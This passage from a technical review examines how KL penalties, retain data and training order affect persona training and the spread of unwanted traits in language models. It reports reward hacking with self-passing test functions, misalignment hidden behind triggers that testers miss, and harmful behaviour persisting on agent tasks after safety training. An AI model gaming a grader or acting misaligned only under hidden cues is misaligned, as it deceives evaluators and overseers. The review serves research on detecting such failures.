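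Character training also changed some benchmark scores. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the deliberately malicious persona, but Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also fell with two benevolent personas. The score was 54.7% before training, 47.4% with the loving persona and 47.9% with one meant to promote human flourishing, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. MMLU scores barely changed, and scores on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points. Gemma's TruthfulQA score rose slightly with both personas, so the constitutions alone do not explain Qwen's loss.

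Training also made the three models more alike. Maiya and colleagues had each model repeatedly choose which of two traits to adopt, drawing from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often the model chose them. The average rank correlation between the models was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The anchors evidently allowed broad changes in character, but the experiments did not vary them, so the results don't show how much drift the anchors prevented.

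Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, writes that imprinting a character is easy but matching the data to the developer's intentions is hard. He also reports that Qwen's existing personality was harder to replace than Llama's or Gemma's. A weak anchor may therefore affect models quite differently, since it pulls each one back toward its own starting point.

### DPO and a KL penalty compared

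*Objective Matters* compares DPO, ordinary supervised training and supervised training with a KL penalty on the same harmless tasks. Dark Triad scores rose clearly with DPO and ordinary supervised training after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, but barely drifted with the KL penalty.

It is unclear what this result shows about anchors. The printed DPO loss leaves out the reference model, so a run with that loss would have had no anchor. The KL weight was only 0.001, and the printed formula subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward divergence. Both formulas may be wrong only in the write-up and not in the code.

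The model with the least personality drift was also easier to jailbreak. Averaged over five kinds of jailbreak and all training lengths, attacks on the mathematics models succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty, the highest rate of the six objectives tested. The rate was 8.5% with ordinary supervised training, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On the three other datasets, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point. According to the study, the penalty slows the rise in jailbreaks as training continues, which an average over training lengths could hide. Even so, stable scores on a personality test do not guarantee that a model still refuses harmful requests.

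### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can preserve old skills even without an explicit anchor. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO without a KL penalty in some runs and supervised training in others. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their scores on six general benchmarks, while the supervised models lost old skills as they improved on the new task.

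Lambert quotes a near-perfect correlation between forgetting and forward KL divergence on the new task's prompts. This result comes from a toy experiment in which a small network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. In that experiment, divergence predicted forgetting much better than the size of the weight changes, which had an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the R² between divergence and forgetting was 0.71.

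The solution above helps explain why GRPO stays close to the reference model. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β shrinks toward zero. The probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same very large factor before normalization, so the best distribution is the reference model's own with the wrong answers removed. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the reference. That divergence is −log μ, where μ is the reference model's chance of answering correctly. If the reference model is correct half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Supervised training on outside answers can end much further away, because those answers may be correct but written in a form the model would rarely have used.

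Two further experiments support this account. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the correct labels that would require the least divergence, and supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, a method that sampled answers from the model and trained only on the correct ones behaved much like GRPO. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers rather than from penalizing its mistakes.

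A persona developer could apply this by sampling many answers from the model and training on those that show the trait. But if the reference model shows the trait in only one answer in a thousand, a model that always shows it must diverge from the reference by at least 6.9 nats, ten times the minimum for a task the reference already solves half the time. Shenfeld and colleagues measured retention of general skills, which a model can keep while picking up a new habit. For example, reinforcement learning helped spread mentions of goblins through ChatGPT's answers.

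### A penalty under the default prompt

Zhao and colleagues show how badly an unwanted habit can spread in reinforcement learning, and how the placement of the penalty affects it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems with an exploitable grader. The grader gave full marks if the program passed the real tests, but also if the model wrote its own test function and that function ran without an error, even if it was empty. The training data contained no bad examples, so the flaw was only in the reward.

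All three versions were trained with a system prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The first had no KL penalty, and the second had the ordinary penalty on the training prompts. The third used persona-preserving regularization, which had confined goblins to one system prompt in the supervised experiments. For reinforcement learning, this method also has the model answer problems with no system prompt, and applies a reverse KL penalty to those answers to keep the model close to the original. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05.

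The table gives results on held-out problems, as averages and standard deviations over three runs. An answer counts as a hack if it contains a self-passing test function and the program is wrong.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, prompt that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4 ± 6.3% | 43.3 ± 2.4% | 49.8 ± 7.8% | 53.6 ± 8.7% |
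| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 ± 1.8% | 42.0 ± 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2 ± 3.8% | 45.1 ± 1.5% | 0.2 ± 0.4% | 0.0% |

Without a penalty, accuracy and the hacking rate under the training prompt added up to 95%, so the model cheated on nearly every problem it failed to solve. It did the same when the system prompt told it not to cheat. Either penalty stopped the hacking almost completely.

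The case for moving the penalty to the default prompt therefore rests on accuracy, where the evidence is weaker. The 3.5-point gap under the training prompt is about five of the 150 test problems, and the ranges of the two methods overlap. The default-prompt penalty scored 3 to 5 points higher under all four system prompts tested, but the same three trained models produced all four scores, so the results are not independent.

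Ordinary KL might also have done better at a weight below 0.05, the only one included in the main comparison. When Zhao and colleagues varied the weight of their own penalty from 0.01 to 1, hacking stayed at or below 0.7%, except under a prompt that explained the loophole and invited the model to use it. Larger weights mainly lowered accuracy.

A penalty applied under one prompt stopped hacking under another, which is surprising because the same kind of penalty in the supervised experiments left the habit at full strength under its training prompt. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that supervised examples demonstrate the habit directly, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward what the model happens to write. If the penalty makes hacking rarer under every prompt, the model seldom tries it and there is little hacking to reinforce.

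The ordinary penalty's success also seems to depend on the model not finding the loophole. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e²⁰, or about 500 million. On problems the model can't solve, the optimal distribution would then consist almost entirely of hacks unless the reference model was extremely unlikely to write one. But the formula describes where training would eventually end, and these runs stopped after 200 updates.

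In persona training, a penalty under the default prompt may keep the model from discovering an unwanted way to earn reward, but also from discovering a wanted trait that the original model rarely shows. Training on some supervised examples of the trait before reinforcement learning might avoid the second problem, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

### The cost of a larger β

Kaczér and colleagues varied β while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to reason before answering grade-school mathematics questions. Because the task is harmless and they measured only accuracy, the experiment shows how much the penalty reduces accuracy but not whether it preserves the model's other behavior.

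| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| β = 0 | 90.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| β = 1 | 61.3% |

At β = 0.1, the model kept most of its improvement, and at 0.3 it kept about half. At β = 1, it scored five points lower than before training. Under the solution above, with a reward for correct answers, the best distribution is always at least as accurate as the reference model. If the reference model had the same 66.3% chance of being correct on each question, the best distribution would reach 84% even at β = 1. Training may have ended well short of that distribution, as in the programming experiment. With 100 test questions and three runs, the drop could also be chance.

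Retain data had no such drawback. Kaczér and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning batches with supervised batches of general chat data. Accuracy was 91.3% with 5% chat data and 93.7% with 20%. Training on chat data does not conflict with a reward for correct mathematics, but it could conflict with a reward for playfulness.

### Keeping the ability to adopt a persona

Training on an unrelated task can also weaken a model's ability to play characters. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems, using GRPO with a KL penalty and a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.1%, but the model's score for staying consistent with an assigned character on PersonaGym, a test of role-playing, fell from 3.19 to 3.06. Supervised training on the same problems lowered that score more, to 2.53.

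The reward took no account of style, but style can still affect it. Suppose the model first picks a style s and then solves the problem in that style, with a chance μ(s, x) of being right. Oh and colleagues show that the best distribution over styles is then

p*(s | x) ∝ p₀(s | x) · [ 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x) ]

If the model is playful half the time and plain otherwise, and it solves 60% of problems when playful and 80% when plain, then at β = 0.1 the share of playful answers falls to about 43%. The reward reduces playfulness only because playful answers are wrong more often.

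Their remedy adds a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt for each training question and still rewards only correct answers. Because the KL penalty is computed on the training prompts, it now also compares the trained model with the reference model when both are prompted with a persona.

This version scored 3.41 for consistency and 86.4% on GSM8K. Its accuracy in mathematics also depended less on the persona. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, accuracy under the least favorable persona was 41.0%, compared with 34.0% after standard reinforcement learning and 28.6% before training. None of the test personas had appeared in training.

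The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain in consistency. An anchor can at best preserve the original score of 3.19, and the new score was higher. Practice at solving problems in character may also have helped, but the study did not vary the penalty and the prompts separately. It also gives no error ranges for the consistency scores. Supervised training with persona prompts on answers that another model had rewritten in character reached a consistency score of 3.31, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 78.7%.

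## Whether the protection lasts and what tests miss

A KL penalty or a retain set influences a model only while it trains. Companies often train a model again later to update its knowledge or add a skill, and people who download an open model fine-tune it themselves. The most direct evidence on the effects of this later training comes from experiments with deliberately harmful data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared models they had anchored to give bad advice only about medicine with the generally misaligned models that ordinary training produced.

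### How stable the narrow models are

The comparison used three pairs of models. In one pair, training adjusted a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's activations. The other two used LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. All changes were confined to layer 24 of 48.

The researchers scaled the trained weights up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow models typically needed larger weights to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general models' lowest loss.

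Next, they mixed random noise into the trained weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here x is the trained weights, y is noise at right angles to them, and ε is the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. The loss rose faster for the narrow model in every pair. This result shows how easily noise erases the bad medical advice, but not whether general misalignment comes back.

When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training on the medical data, both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. The narrow behavior therefore seems to depend on having the penalty in the loss.

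It is less clear why the general models fit the medical data better. According to another comment on these results, a conditional rule, besides missing some medical questions altogether, may have to split its probability between good and bad advice on borderline ones. For example, a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions, and assigns a 95% probability that a question about jaw pain is medical, has to keep some probability for a good answer, while a model that gives bad advice on everything does not.

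A rough calculation suggests that this hedging adds little to the loss. If the model gives the harmful-advice rule 95% probability, and the good-advice rule would almost never produce the training answer, hedging raises the loss on the whole answer by −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. This increase occurs only once per answer, because the first harmful words settle which rule applies. Over 200 tokens, it averages less than 0.0003 nats per token. Hedging could explain a large gap only if the model were often unsure which rule applied, or occasionally confident in the wrong one.

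Participants in the discussion also objected that language models are good at recognizing medical questions, and that a narrow model could treat every doubtful case as medical without becoming malicious in general. They added that any second term in the loss would normally worsen the fit to the training data. The hedging account remains a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it is correct, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical.

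### Fine-tuning the model again

The continued training was a hard test because it reused the data that had favored general misalignment. Later training on other data, such as tax law, might not push the model in that direction. The result applies more directly to a developer who anchors a playful persona and later trains on more playful examples without the anchor. Spillover could then return even if the first model passed every test.

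Earlier training can also make a later trait harder to contain. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on one habit with no system prompt, then on a second habit with one. They measured containment as the gap between how often the second habit appeared under its own prompt and under others. For sycophancy, the gap was 20.7 points without the earlier training and 7.4 points when the model had first learned to mention goblins.

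The effect looked larger when both stages taught the same habit, but much of the increase was left over from the first stage. With only the second stage, goblin training under a separate prompt, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts, compared with 68.0% after both stages. The first stage alone had already produced 46.4%, so the goblin-then-sycophancy result is better evidence that training history matters.

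Zhao and colleagues found that the first stage moved the model's internal representations of other system prompts closer to that of its default persona. They think this makes habits learned under those prompts spread more easily. None of these runs used a penalty, so they don't show whether anchoring either stage would have helped. The results are still a reason to repeat the spillover tests whenever the default model changes, even if the persona data stay the same.

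A strong anchor may also make the target trait less durable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training at several anchoring strengths, followed by fine-tuning on other tasks. Among the settings that preserved helpfulness, the models that had moved further from the reference model kept more of their safety afterwards. Safety was the target trait, so the result doesn't show that a looser anchor protects other behavior.

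One precaution is to anchor the later run too, using the persona-trained model as the reference model. *Objective Matters* gives this some support, because at its larger training budgets, personality scores drifted less with a KL penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning. But a company that publishes its weights can't make others use the penalty.

### When clean examples teach a condition

Retain data can also appear to remove a trait when the model has only learned to show it in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes, and the model passed the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

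In the insecure-code experiment, most of the misalignment under the system prompt that asks for a Python string remained even with much more retain data. When the share of ordinary chat rose from 10% to 80%, the misalignment rate fell from 25.0% to 22.3% for GPT-4o and from 43.3% to 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

Training on 10,000 chat examples after the insecure code worked better for GPT-4o. Misalignment under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty.

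In those experiments, the harmful data would have caused misalignment on their own, and the clean data restricted where the misalignment appeared. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a model learn a trait that it doesn't learn from the other data alone.

Their main experiment tested a harmless behavior, answering in German. A model instructed to answer in German continued lists of numbers for a user with a particular name, so the lists contained no German. Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added to the training data similar lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. Trained on both, the model answered in German up to 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never on the prompts without it.

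They found a smaller effect with examples of reward hacking, all of which had a system prompt asking for that behavior. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. With clean examples added, the rate rose to 15.7%, while misalignment under an ordinary assistant prompt stayed near its original level.

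Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a regression with two inputs, the task and the trigger (here, the name). Suppose the strength of the trait is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task and b is the weight on the name. The task is multiplied by 3 because it takes up much more of the prompt. Fitting the original examples requires 3a + b = 1. Training tends to produce small weights, and the smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. When an ordinary question contains the name but not the task, the model then shows the trait at a strength of only 0.1.

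Clean examples of the same task, without the name or the trait, also require 3a = 0. This leaves a = 0 and b = 1, so the name alone now brings out the full trait. The numbers are only an illustration of how clean data can move the trait from the task to the name.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the others in task and format. In the reward-hacking experiment, the clean examples that produced the strongest effect were the untrained model's own answers under an ordinary assistant prompt. A careful developer might build a retain set the same way. General instruction data had a weaker effect or none. Matching the format of the training data helps protect refusals, but it also sharpens the contrast that the model can use to learn conditional behavior.

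This is not a problem if the condition is the persona's own system prompt and the developer wants the trait only there. The risk is greater when data come from several sources, each with its own template, and one source has an unnoticed trait. In the number experiment, removing the names eliminated the effect. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest standardizing such features before mixing sources, although they have not tested this as a defense. Their language-model results come from two small models and data made for the experiments.

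A KL penalty under the default prompt may create a similar contrast, since it teaches the model to keep its old behavior when the trigger is absent. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with risky financial advice, the penalty widened the average gap between triggered and other prompts from about 20 to 60 points. A wider gap would help a company confine a playful tone to one prompt, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger would miss nearly all of the misalignment.

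The trigger can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught a Hitler persona, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but some did under a prompt that told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

### What an average divergence hides

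A low average KL divergence on the retain prompts doesn't rule out large changes on a few of them. Suppose a model originally gives careful answers 99% of the time. After training, it still does so on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining prompt the rate falls to 1%. Treating each answer as either careful or careless, the forward KL on that prompt is

0.99 · log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

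The complete reversal on one question comes to only 0.0045 nats when averaged over all 1,000 prompts. The average would be the same if careless answers had risen from 1% to about 2.3% on every prompt, so a developer who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart.

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any behavior's probability to the square root of half the KL divergence. For 0.0045 nats, the limit is 4.7 percentage points, but it applies to the average change over the prompts, not the change on each one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, that limiting how far the weights can move restricts improvement as well as deterioration and so doesn't certify that a model is safe.

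Changes at a few tokens can also have large effects. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one version of the training, the next-token distribution barely changed at more than 98% of positions. Yet replacing fewer than 4% of the original model's tokens with the trained model's raised accuracy on a competition test from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's level. Replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the original model's erased the gain.

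Most of the substituted words looked reasonable to a human reader but led the model to different solutions. Supervised training changed many more positions, so averaging across positions may hide less of its effect. These experiments involved mathematics, but a persona could depend on similarly few choices, such as whether an answer opens with praise or a correction.

### Response length and other formats

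Sometimes a test shows a real change in behavior, but the developer attributes it to the wrong cause. *An Emergent Mirage* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the protection appeared to last because the second round of harmful training no longer misaligned it.

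But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. They don't explain why length had this effect, and they tested general behavior with only eight questions. Still, a developer who replaces short, harmful answers with long, careful ones can't attribute the whole improvement to the safer content.

Persona tests have a similar weakness, because most take place in chat. A follow-up experiment applied the persona classifier from Maiya and colleagues to ten of their personas, produced by ordinary character training. In chat, the classifier's F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the three base models. When the same models wrote emails as agents with tools, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, still above the score of about 0.09 expected from guessing.

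Most of the loss disappeared when the models were asked to draft an email without the tools, so the agent setting seems to matter more than the email task. Some of the drop may come from the classifier, which learned to recognize personas from chat responses. A weaker persona may also be appropriate in an email written for someone else. Even so, a developer can't assume that a persona measured in chat will be equally strong in an agent.

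Unwanted behavior can remain on agent tasks after it disappears from chat. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to reward hack. Safety training removed the models' misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agent tasks.

Turning on visible reasoning can also change how often a model gives unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues gave harmful requests to Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, without changing the weights. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe final answers to 40.8% of the requests with reasoning on and 31.7% with it off. The researchers judged the reasoning separately, because it can contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal.

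### Tests that would catch these failures

Each test below needs the reference model and an unprotected fine-tuned model for comparison.

| Possible failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover returns after further training | Continue training copies without the penalty, one on persona data and one on an unrelated task | Spillover rises toward the unprotected model's rate |
| The trait appears only in certain contexts | Ask each question with and without the subject, template or system prompt of the training data | The unwanted behavior is much more common with the cue |
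| Clean data strengthen a hidden trait | Test a model trained on the full mixture as well as models trained on each source | The full mixture produces a trait that no source produced alone |
| A low average KL hides large changes | Record the divergence for each prompt and token, and read the most changed answers | A few prompts or tokens have very high divergence |
| Response length explains the protection | Match the lengths of persona and retain answers, then repeat the training | The protection weakens or disappears |
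| Results in chat don't apply elsewhere | Repeat the tests in agent tasks, in other formats and with reasoning on | Trait uptake falls or spillover rises |

Detecting rare changes requires many test prompts. If training has reversed the model's behavior on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of the affected ones. The sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

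For the format test, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* replaces the chat template with five neutral exchanges labeled "User" and "Assistant", followed by the test question, without changing the model's weights. Any classifier or judge also needs checking in the new format, because its errors may look like a loss of character.

Hidden conditions are the hardest to test for because no list of cues is complete. But a developer has the training data and could train a simple classifier on it to separate persona prompts from retain prompts. The words and formatting the classifier relies on would be good cues to add to the test questions, since the fine-tuned model could have learned to rely on them too.
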